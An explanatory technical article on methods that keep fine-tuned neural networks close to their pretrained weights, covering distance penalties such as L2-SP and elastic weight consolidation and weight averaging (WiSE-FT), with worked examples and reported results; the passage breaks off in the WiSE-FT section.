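# Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained weights: distance penalties, weight averaging, grafting, and pruning and rescaling of weight changes

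## How fine-tuning changes weights, and what a model can lose

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained at length on general data. Developers use it to specialise a general model. For example, they might take a language model that can continue almost any text and train it a little more on medical questions, or on conversations in which an assistant declines dangerous requests. The extra training changes the network's weights, the numbers inside it, and the changes that add a new skill can damage old ones. Some methods try to limit this damage by keeping the weights near their starting values. They may penalise distance from those values during training, average the old weights with the new, copy over only a few of the new weights, or delete most of the changes and enlarge the rest.

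### Weights, loss and training

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Llama3-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. They determine the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many positions. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

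w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here the gradient ∇L(w) is the list of those responses, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Pretraining repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward signal favours the better ones.

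Here, w0 denotes the pretrained weights and w1 the fine-tuned weights. If fine-tuning starts from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests, w0 denotes the released weights, which include the effects of that safety training. The delta is the difference w1 − w0, with one number per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named it the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding the delta to w0 gives back the fine-tuned model, so anyone who has both sets of weights can shrink or edit the delta without further training.

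Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning take less memory and compute by leaving each chosen weight matrix unchanged and training two thin matrices beside it. The product of the thin matrices has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it, so LoRA also produces a delta.

Some of a delta is random drift rather than useful learning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on a restricted version of it, and followed the weights for a long time. Their optimiser, Adam, makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps agree in direction, but only about η√t if the direction flips at random from one batch of data to the next. At three learning rates, the late movement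 followed the random pattern, and the models kept drifting away from w0 long after they had adapted to the new data. This is one reason to expect the learning rate to matter, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that low rates partly reduce forgetting.

### Gains on the new task, losses on the old ones

Two scores describe the outcome of fine-tuning. Target performance is how well the fine-tuned model does the new task, and source performance is how well it still does what the pretrained model could do. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, a survey of models that handle both images and text, give the pair a formal shape. Let φ(w, D) be the score of a model with weights w on data D, with T for the new task and S for the data of pretraining. The developer wants

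φ(w1, D_T) − φ(w0, D_T) to be large, and |φ(w1, D_S) − φ(w0, D_S)| to be small.

Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss only on D_T, so the loss does not measure any fall in the second score. The amount of conflict to expect depends on the task gap, which is how much the new task and its data differ from those of pretraining. For a model pretrained on everyday photographs and captions, the gap is small if the new task is captioning more photographs and large if it is interpreting medical scans.

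Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of source performance through fine-tuning. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) give an example in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama3-8B on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy on RTE rose from 0.819 to 0.890. In a separate run, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and its score there rose from 0.552 to 0.636. They then evaluated both fine-tuned models on four general tests.

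| Test | Before | After RTE | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.792 | 0.075 | 0.490 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 0.591 | 0.000 | 0.443 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.659 | 0.255 | 0.537 |
| C-Eval (general knowledge, in Chinese) | 0.439 | 0.231 | 0.332 |

MMLU offers four options per question, so 0.255 is about what random guessing would score. The model gained seven points on RTE but lost nearly every other ability the tests could detect.

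A drop in source performance can mean that fine-tuning erased knowledge or only suppressed behaviour, and a benchmark score alone does not separate the two. RTE answers are one of two labels, so a model fine-tuned on RTE may reply to a programming exercise in the same style and score zero with its knowledge of code largely intact. Luo and colleagues observed a similar effect in a model they pretrained on English and French passages and then fine-tuned on English only. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth training step. Up to about that step, though, its internal representations still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones, and putting French back into the training data restored the language at once. Later, the representations decayed too, and the model relearned French much less readily.

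Collapse is also not the usual result. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with the versions they started from. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. They counted question by question because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same average score. Even by this count, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting in commonly used training pipelines. After instruction tuning, forgetting was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. The RTE run, which trained every weight without constraint on a very narrow dataset, is best read as an example of how severe the damage can be.

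### The length of a delta

Suppose a model had only four weights and fine-tuning produced the delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Its L1 length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. Its L2 length, the straight-line distance between w0 and w1, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = √0.30 ≈ 0.55.

L2 length gives more weight to large entries than L1 length does. The 0.4 makes up 40% of the L1 length here but 53% of the squared L2 length. The L2 length would fall to 0.5 if the same L1 length were spread evenly, as in (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and rise to 1.0 if it were all in one entry, as in (1, 0, 0, 0).

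In real models, the delta has many tiny entries. Huang, Cheng and Wang give a typical size of around 0.0001, or about 1% of the corresponding weight. Eight billion entries of that size give an L2 length of about 9 and an L1 length of 800,000. Raw lengths are therefore hard to compare across models, and Luo and colleagues use a relative distance, the L2 length of the delta divided by the L2 length of w0.

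### Three meanings of "a small change"

People who say that a method changes a model only slightly may mean that few weights changed, that the total distance between the old and new weights is small, or that the model behaves much as before. Any one of these can be true when the others are false.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines update sparsity as the share of weights that are the same before and after training, treating values within 0.00001 of each other as equal. Among the released models in the study, supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96% unchanged. These percentages can overstate how many weights received no update, because the models store each weight in 16 bits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity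 for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding in that format erases any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity disappears after a correction for storage precision, although rounding does not explain why the small updates repeatedly occur in the same weights.

LoRA makes counting harder still, because the number of trained parameters differs from the number of changed weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), LoRA trained a number of parameters equal to 0.16% of those in the model OLMo-1B, but it produced an update for every entry of the matrices it targeted.

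Changing very few weights can also ruin a model. The same researchers set a single weight of Mistral-7B to zero, one that earlier work had found to cause a spike in the network's internal signals. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, fell from 80.3% to 25.6%. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two such weights lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 27.0%. That model's largest weights have a magnitude of about 0.83, so the L2 length of this change is at most 1.2. Changing each of the model's 1.28 billion weights by 0.0001 would be less destructive, yet the length of that change would be about 3.6. Magnitude is not a guide to which weights are dangerous to remove, since zeroing the two largest in five other models had no measurable effect.

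A model's weights can also move a long distance without changing its behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which swapping two neurons in a hidden layer and making the matching swap in the next layer changes many entries in the network's list of weights, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder neurons wholesale, but the example shows that a given distance does not always correspond to the same amount of change in behaviour.

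Models' behaviour has to be compared on particular inputs, for instance by KL divergence, which measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. Two models can agree closely on medical questions but differ on code, so a claim of "little change in behaviour" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs.

### Why limit the change

The most common reason to keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting weights is to preserve general skills, as in the RTE case. A second reason is robustness. A fine-tuned model may do very well on data like its training examples but worse than before on variations, such as sketches of the objects it learned to recognise in photographs. A third reason is to preserve safety training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists safety and alignment behaviour among the things that fine-tuning can degrade. A company that adapts a chat model to its own documents,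 for example, does not want the model to become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The remaining motive, saving storage, is unrelated to forgetting. At 16 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and a hundred fine-tuned versions take up 1.6 terabytes. If 99% of a delta's entries could be set to zero, the rest would take up about half a gigabyte, at six bytes for each remaining value and its position. One copy of w0 plus a hundred such deltas would take up about 64 gigabytes.

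These aims can conflict, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. Someone compressing a delta wants the rebuilt model to behave like w1, so a perfect compression method would also reproduce w1's forgetting. Someone protecting general skills wants a model that behaves like w0 everywhere except on the new task. Robustness concerns variations on the target task, which a test of source performance may not cover at all. A model can also keep its math and coding skills while refusing fewer harmful requests.

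### When the methods act and what they need

Some methods intervene during training, and others modify the finished weights. They also differ in what they need. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has only the pretrained and fine-tuned weights.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning (replay) | During training | Control of the training run, task data, pretraining data |
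| Penalty on distance from w0 | During training | Control of the training run, task data, w0 |
| Low-rank adapters | During training | Control of the training run, task data, w0 |
| Averaging w0 and w1 | Afterwards | Both sets of weights; some data to choose the shares |
| Copying a few fine-tuned weights into w0 | Afterwards | Both sets of weights; task data if an optimiser selects the weights |
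| Dropping most of the delta and rescaling the rest | Afterwards | Both sets of weights |

Replay is the most direct way to counter forgetting, and *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that it works well. But replay requires pretraining data, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that these data are wholly or partly proprietary for most modern language models. The weights are often public even when the data are not, which explains much of the interest in methods that use w0 as a substitute for the pretraining data.

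Huang, Cheng and Wang stress that tuning is easier when a method edits the delta after training. A method that acts during training usually has a setting to tune, and each new value requires another training run. Editing a finished delta takes little computation, so a developer can try twenty settings in an afternoon. However, a method that starts from w1 has to work with the delta that unrestrained training produced, whereas a penalty during training can steer the weights towards a different solution that does the new task while staying closer to the pretrained weights.

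## A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights (L2-SP)

The most direct way to keep a model near w0 during training is to add a cost for moving away from it. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, based the cost on the squared L2 length of the delta and named the method L2-SP, with SP for "starting point". If L(w) is the loss on the new task, training minimises

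L(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w0‖²

where ‖w − w0‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the delta and μ is the penalty strength. The half only simplifies the derivative, which is μ(w − w0). With plain gradient descent, each training step becomes

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ημ(w − w0)

The last term moves every weight back towards its pretrained value by a small fraction, ημ, of its distance from that value. The term is zero at the start of training and grows as the weights move away.

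Many new tasks also need a new output layer. For example, a network pretrained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories needs a new last layer before it can sort them into 120 dog breeds. The new layer starts from random numbers, which are not worth preserving, so Li and colleagues gave its weights v a separate penalty, (β/2)‖v‖², which pulls them towards zero. In their experiments, L2-SP added less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step, although the computer has to keep a copy of w0 in memory.

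### Pulling towards w0 or towards zero

L2-SP is a small change to weight decay, a much older method that uses the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to pull every weight towards zero. This is reasonable for a network that starts from random values, because it discourages large weights that fit noise in the data. It is an odd choice for fine-tuning, because it pulls the model away from the pretrained weights w0, which took a great deal of computation to find. Weight decay was nonetheless the standard penalty for fine-tuning when Li and colleagues proposed L2-SP.

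Weight decay and L2-SP correspond to different prior beliefs about the weights. Suppose that, before seeing the new data, we believe each weight w follows a bell curve with centre c and variance 1/μ. The negative logarithm of that bell curve is the penalty (μ/2)(w − c)² plus a constant. If the loss L is the negative log-likelihood of the data, summed over the examples, then minimising L plus the penalty finds the most probable weights given the prior and the data. Weight decay sets c to zero, and L2-SP sets it to w0. The choice of centre should therefore matter most when there are few new examples to outweigh the prior.

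L2-SP and weight decay differ most on a weight that the new task does not use, so that its task-loss gradient is always zero. If the weight's pretrained value is 0.5, L2-SP leaves it there, while weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ημ at every step. With a factor of 0.999, the weight falls to 0.18 after 1,000 steps, which harms any old skill that relied on it without helping the new task.

### How much of the change survives

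For a weight that the new task does use, a short calculation shows how far it moves under L2-SP. Let w* be the value that minimises the new task's loss when there is no penalty. The slope of the loss is zero at w*, so close to that point the loss is roughly a parabola:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + (h/2)(w − w*)²

The curvature h measures how quickly the loss rises as the weight leaves w*. With the penalty, and without the constant, the quantity to minimise is

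(h/2)(w − w*)² + (μ/2)(w − w0)²

Its derivative is zero at the minimum:

h(w − w*) + μ(w − w0) = 0

Replacing w − w* with (w − w0) − (w* − w0) and collecting terms gives

(h + μ)(w − w0) = h(w* − w0)

and therefore

w − w0 = [h/(h + μ)] × (w* − w0)

The penalised solution keeps a fraction h/(h + μ) of the unpenalised change. In a network with many weights, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian. Li and colleagues show that the same formula holds along each of its eigenvectors, which are the directions in which the loss curves independently of the others.

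For the earlier four-weight delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), assume that each eigenvector corresponds to a single weight and that the curvatures are 4, 1, 1 and 0.25. With μ = 1, the fractions kept are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the delta becomes (0.32, −0.15, 0.10, 0.02). Other values of μ give the following results.

| μ | Delta | L2 length | Share of the loss reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, −0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.55 | 100% |
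| 0.1 | (0.39, −0.27, 0.18, 0.07) | 0.51 | 99.8% |
| 1 | (0.32, −0.15, 0.10, 0.02) | 0.37 | 92% |
| 10 | (0.11, −0.03, 0.02, 0.00) | 0.12 | 44% |

At μ = 1, the penalty shortens the delta by a third, but the model keeps 92% of the improvement on the new task. The penalty shrinks most the entries that contribute little to that improvement, whereas averaging w0 and w1 shrinks every entry by the same factor.

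Li and colleagues call the assumptions behind this calculation highly simplifying. The loss of a real network is not a single parabola, and the result of training depends on the starting weights as well as on the weights the penalty pulls towards. Their paper cites earlier work by Grachten and Chacón, who pulled the weights towards pretrained values but started training from random ones, and got results similar to training from scratch.

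The formula also contains no information about the old task, since h is the curvature of the new task's loss. So the first weight in the example keeps 80% of its change even if the model's old skills depend heavily on it.

### Tests on image recognition

Li and colleagues compared the penalty with ordinary weight decay when fine-tuning ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier. They used one copy pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and another pretrained on Places 365, a collection of scenes. The new tasks had much less data. MIT Indoors has 67 kinds of room with 80 training images each, Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds with 100 each, and Caltech 256 has 257 categories of object, from which they drew 30 or 60 images per category. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and averaged accuracy on the new task over five runs.

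To measure performance on the source task, they put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network and tested it without retraining.

| New task (pretraining data) | Target accuracy, weight decay | Target accuracy, L2-SP | Source points lost, weight decay | Source points lost, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors (Places 365) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs (ImageNet) | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
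| Caltech 256, 30 images (ImageNet) | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images (ImageNet) | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The pretrained network scored 54.7% on Places 365. After fine-tuning on MIT Indoors, its Places 365 score fell to about 31% with weight decay and 49% with L2-SP. L2-SP also did better than weight decay on every new task, so in these experiments retaining accuracy on the original task did not reduce accuracy on the new one. On Caltech 256, the gain over weight decay was 2.0 points with 30 images per category and 1.1 points with 60, which fits the idea that a good prior matters most when data are scarce.

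Putting the old output layer back is a strict test, because that layer works only if the old features are in their old places. A network that had rearranged its features without losing any information would still score badly. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the networks' internal signals before and after fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs. With L2-SP, the old signals explained nearly all of the variation in the new ones in the first layers and about 60% at the deepest layers. With weight decay, the signals changed noticeably even in the first layers, and the match at the deepest layers was quite low.

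They then swapped the sources, starting the object tasks from the network pretrained on scenes and the scene task from the one pretrained on objects. Accuracy was lower, but L2-SP still beat weight decay on every task. So w0 can be a useful reference point even when pretraining was on a less similar problem. Both sources were huge collections of ordinary photographs, though, so the result is little evidence about more distant tasks, such as classifying medical scans.

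Freezing the first layers is a cruder way to preserve pretrained features. It considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but no choice of frozen layers did better than L2-SP with all layers trainable.

### What weight decay does to old skills

The source-task comparison includes no run without a penalty, so it does not show how much of the 24.1-point loss on Places 365 came from learning the new task and how much came from the pull towards zero.

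Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the effect of weight decay directly, on a very small scale. Their network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so its weights store a single picture, here of a butterfly. They repeatedly fine-tuned it on one region of the picture, gradually turning the butterfly into something like a fly and back, and measured the damage to the rest. Adding weight decay during fine-tuning increased the damage. At strengths of 0.0001 and above, the network could not learn the new images at all. They suggest that this is probably because the loss covers only part of the picture, so the easiest way to shrink the weights is to degrade the rest. The same mechanism shrinks the unused weight from 0.5 to 0.18.

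The result comes from one picture and a network with about 29,000 weights, and its importance for language models depends on the settings. Most language-model fine-tuning uses AdamW, a variant of the optimiser Adam. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, which weakens the pull on weights with large gradients. AdamW avoids this by applying the decay separately, after the Adam step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.01, both common choices, each step shrinks a weight by one part in ten million, or about 0.1% over 10,000 steps. Huang, Cheng and Wang reported a typical change of about 1% for fine-tuned language models, so decay at these settings is unlikely to be a major cause of forgetting.

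The same separate step can pull towards w0. If u is the result of the Adam step, the update is

w ← u − ημ(u − w0)

In *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Tian, Huang and Kira (2024) write L2-SP for Adam in this form and note that this is not exactly equivalent to adding the penalty to the loss. They also point out that low-rank adapters need no special penalty, because ordinary weight decay on an adapter's two thin matrices shrinks the delta, which pulls the whole model towards w0.

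The learning rate and optimiser also affect forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes a low learning rate as an implicit pull towards the pretrained model's features. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), optimisers based on Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW when small language models were fine-tuned to the same loss on the new data. The measured benefit of L2-SP therefore depends on the optimiser and learning rate of the baseline run.

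### Weighting the distance by importance

L2-SP treats a change of 0.1 as equally costly in every weight, but old skills depend on some weights far more than on others. Elastic weight consolidation, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced two years before L2-SP, gives each weight its own factor:

(μ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w0ᵢ)²

The paper compares the penalty to a spring that anchors the weights to the old solution. The spring's stiffness for each weight is Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate Fᵢ, a program runs the pretrained model on inputs from the old task and measures how strongly the log-probability of each output responds to a tiny change in that weight. It squares these responses, averages them over the outputs, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and then averages over the inputs. If Fᵢ is zero, the weight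 has no effect on the model's predictions for those inputs and can move freely.

The old data determine the values of some weights almost exactly but leave others very uncertain. Elastic weight consolidation uses this knowledge as a prior, which it approximates with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value and narrow where F is large. In the parabola calculation, the surviving fraction becomes h/(h + μF). Suppose μ = 1 and, in the four-weight example, the old task gives the first weight an F of 10 and the last an F of 0.1. The first entry of the delta then falls from 0.32 to 0.11, and the last rises from 0.02 to 0.07. This protects the old skill better but removes much of the change that most helps the new task.

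Li and colleagues expected this version to beat plain L2-SP, but it did so only slightly, and only on the source tasks. There it preserved 0.4 to 0.6 points more accuracy. After fine-tuning on MIT Indoors, for instance, accuracy on Places 365 fell by 4.9 points instead of 5.3. On the new tasks, accuracy was between 0 and 0.4 points lower than with plain L2-SP. Their explanation is that they were aiming only for accuracy on the new task, and information about what matters to the old task has little bearing on that. Plain L2-SP had also already reduced the source losses to about five points or less, which left little room for improvement. A longer sequence of tasks, or a larger gap between tasks, would be a better test of the Fisher weights.

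Researchers still use the idea for language models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) scales a penalty on adapter weights by the curvature of the loss, and reports a better balance between learning mathematics and keeping the model's earlier abilities.

Li and colleagues also tried penalties meant to leave many weights exactly at their pretrained values. L1-SP replaces the squared distance with μ‖w − w0‖₁, which is μ times the L1 length of the delta. Its pull does not weaken as a weight approaches w0. Under the parabola approximation, it shrinks each change by μ/h and cancels any change smaller than that. With μ = 0.1, the example delta becomes (0.375, −0.2, 0.1, 0). The group version shrinks or cancels changes in blocks, each containing all the incoming weights of one feature detector, so a detector either changes as a whole or keeps its pretrained weights.

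Both did worse than L2-SP. On Caltech 256 with 60 images per category, starting from the scene network, they also did worse than ordinary weight decay. The cause seems to be difficulty with optimisation. The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at w0, where training starts. Its slope jumps there from −μ to μ, and gradient descent handles such corners poorly. Li and colleagues tried an algorithm designed for them, but it lacked momentum and gave poor results, so they smoothed the corner and still saw some instability. Their experiments do not settle whether a delta with few non-zero entries is a bad idea in itself.

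### Is one penalty strength enough?

Even without Fisher weights, a developer could vary the penalty's strength by layer or over time. Tian and colleagues argue against using a single μ, because a large value stops every layer from learning and a small one restrains none of them enough. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, on the clip-art pictures in DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles. They then tested its robustness, rather than its source performance, on clip art and four other styles: photographs, paintings, sketches and quick doodles.

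Their alternative, selective projection decay, decides at every step which layers to pull back. For each layer it computes

c = −g · (w − w0)

where g is the current gradient, so −g is the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and w − w0 is the layer's movement so far. If c is positive, going further the same way should lower the loss, and the layer moves freely. If c is negative, the earlier movement now conflicts with the current data, and the method pulls the layer back. At a strength of 1, the pull cancels any increase in the layer's distance from w0 during that step. Above 1, the distance can shrink.

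| Method and strength | Distance from w0 | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| Selective, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| Selective, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

Two of these runs ended at the same distance from w0, 0.34, but the selective method scored about four points higher on the other styles. Since the total distance was the same, the difference must come from which layers moved and in what direction. The selective rule may remove mostly the random drift that Luo and colleagues observed, because later gradients do not support that movement.

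The collapse of L2-SP at a strength of 0.1 has a different cause, probably that the penalty in the clip-art run held back the output layer too. At a distance of 0.03, the network's features are nearly those of CLIP itself, and those features work well with a trained output layer. Tian and colleagues reached 78% on ImageNet by freezing CLIP and training only a new output layer. The separate term in the objective of Li and colleagues is meant to keep the penalty from holding back the output layer.

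In the same paper, L2-SP helped more on a task that required labeling every pixel of a photograph. It raised the average score on foggy, blurred, noisy or brightened images from 44.0 to 56.7, while the selective method reached 60.1.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, give direct evidence that layers differ in language models. They trained only a few layers of Llama2-7B at a time on mathematics. The untouched model scored 43.95% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 3.29% on AddSub, a simple arithmetic test. Training the two lowest layers, those nearest the input, reduced the MMLU score to 40.37% and did not improve the AddSub score. Training the two highest layers left the MMLU score at 43.85% and raised the AddSub score to 13.42%. Their method therefore penalises adapter deltas at full strength in the lowest third of the layers, gradually reduces the strength through the middle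 third, and applies only a minimum penalty in the top third.

Their main result is less convincing than this layer experiment. They fine-tuned the older Llama-7B on commonsense questions, and its MMLU score fell from 29.8% to 28.3% with the layered penalty, compared with 23.1% with ordinary adapters. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model started only about five points above chance. The 23.1% also comes from another team's paper. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary adapters scored 25.7% after the same commonsense training, which halves the gap. After further training on mathematics and then on instructions, the two methods scored 23.3% and 23.6%, no better than guessing.

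Song, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, set a penalty strength for each weight as well as each layer. They first trained adapters on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and recorded how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. At each step, this contribution is roughly the negative of the gradient times the movement. A weight's importance is the sum of its contributions divided by the square of its overall movement. When they then trained on specialist questions, they penalised the squared change in each weight in proportion to its importance, and gave more important layers a larger share of the penalty. They measured the change from the model after the first stage, not from w0.

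With a three-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the method did well on both general text and medical questions. Perplexity, which is computed from the loss and is better when lower, was 4.94 on general text before fine-tuning. Two-stage training without a penalty ended at 5.15, with 53.1% accuracy on the medical questions. Elastic weight consolidation gave 4.79 and 56.4%, and the new method gave 4.64 and 55.8%. The perplexities below 4.94 probably reflect the extra training on the Pile as much as the protection of older knowledge. Computing the new method's importance scores took 1.2 hours, compared with 26 hours for the Fisher information. With the six-billion-weight GPT-J, the new method's perplexity was only 0.03 lower than that of training without a penalty.

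Making all layers count equally, while keeping the weight-by-weight scores, lowered the Llama model's medical accuracy by 1.4 points and raised its perplexity to 4.74. This is some evidence for varying the penalty's strength across layers. But neither Song and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with a uniform penalty, so although their results show that a penalty helps language models, we don't know how much of the benefit a single well-chosen μ would have given.

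Importance scores can also go out of date. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models of seven to nine billion weights on a sequence of tasks while freezing the 1% of weights with the largest recent squared gradients. They updated this set every 500 steps. In Llama3-8B, the overlap between the first set and later ones (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either) was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% at the end. If the sets were the same size, about 62% of the weights in the first set were still in the last. Updating the set also gave a higher score on the school mathematics test GSM8K than fixing it in advance (61.8% against 59.2%).

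This suggests caution about any method that measures importance once and then relies on it. However, Lin and colleagues froze weights instead of penalising distance, and their scores came from the data the model was currently learning. Those scores reflect what matters to the new tasks, and the set of weights that matter to pretrained knowledge may change more slowly.

The weights that need protection may also form a small and predictable group. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of language models in turn and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that the new data rarely contain. A token's output embedding is the list of weights that a model uses to score that token as the next one. If a token never appears in the new data, every training example pushes its probability down. Fine-tuning on Korean text, for example,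 keeps pushing down the probability of words that occur only in other languages. A small change to the optimiser that protects these embeddings removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven configurations, without harming performance on the new task. Repairing the same embeddings after training recovered less than 5%.

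## Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights (WiSE-FT)

A simpler alternative to a distance penalty is to fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and then average the result with the pretrained weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed this method and named it WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning". The new weights are

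(1 − α)w0 + αw1

where the mixing coefficient α is the share of fine-tuned weights. At α = 0 this is the pretrained model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The same expression can be written as

w0 + α(w1 − w0)

so averaging multiplies every entry of the delta by α. With α = 0.5, the four-weight delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.2, −0.15, 0.1, 0.05), and its L2 length falls from 0.55 to 0.27.

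The result is a single network of the original size, which costs no more to run than w0 or w1.

### Why an average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two networks differs from averaging their outputs, and for most pairs of networks the result is useless. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x, and it still does if the weights are swapped. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

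Networks that start training from different random weights have this problem on a large scale, because nothing causes the same feature detector to form in the same place in each network. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging two such networks gave accuracy no better than chance. In fine-tuning, w1 starts from w0, so most detectors probably keep their places. Two sets of weights are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. Earlier experiments had found this kind of connection between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. WiSE-FT relies on a linear connection between the pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

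Suppose the new task's loss along this line is a parabola with its minimum at w1. The averaged weights are a fraction 1 − α of the distance from w1 to w0, so their loss above the minimum is (1 − α)² of that at w0. At α = 0.5, the model moves half the distance and gets 75% of the improvement.

A high learning rate can break the connection by moving the weights out of the region around w0 and into another low-loss region, with high loss between the two. A new output layer is also a problem, because w0 has no trained counterpart to average it with. CLIP, the image-and-caption model that Wortsman and colleagues mainly used, avoids this problem. Without any fine-tuning, it can classify a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the closest match. The encoded captions serve as the initial output layer, so every weight in w1 has a trained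 counterpart in w0.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted test sets

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet, then tested it on ImageNet and on five other sets of images showing ImageNet categories. Accuracy on these shifted sets measures robustness, but it is also a kind of source performance here, because CLIP could already classify these images before fine-tuning.

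| Test set | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a re-creation of the ImageNet test set) | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs an older classifier got wrong) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
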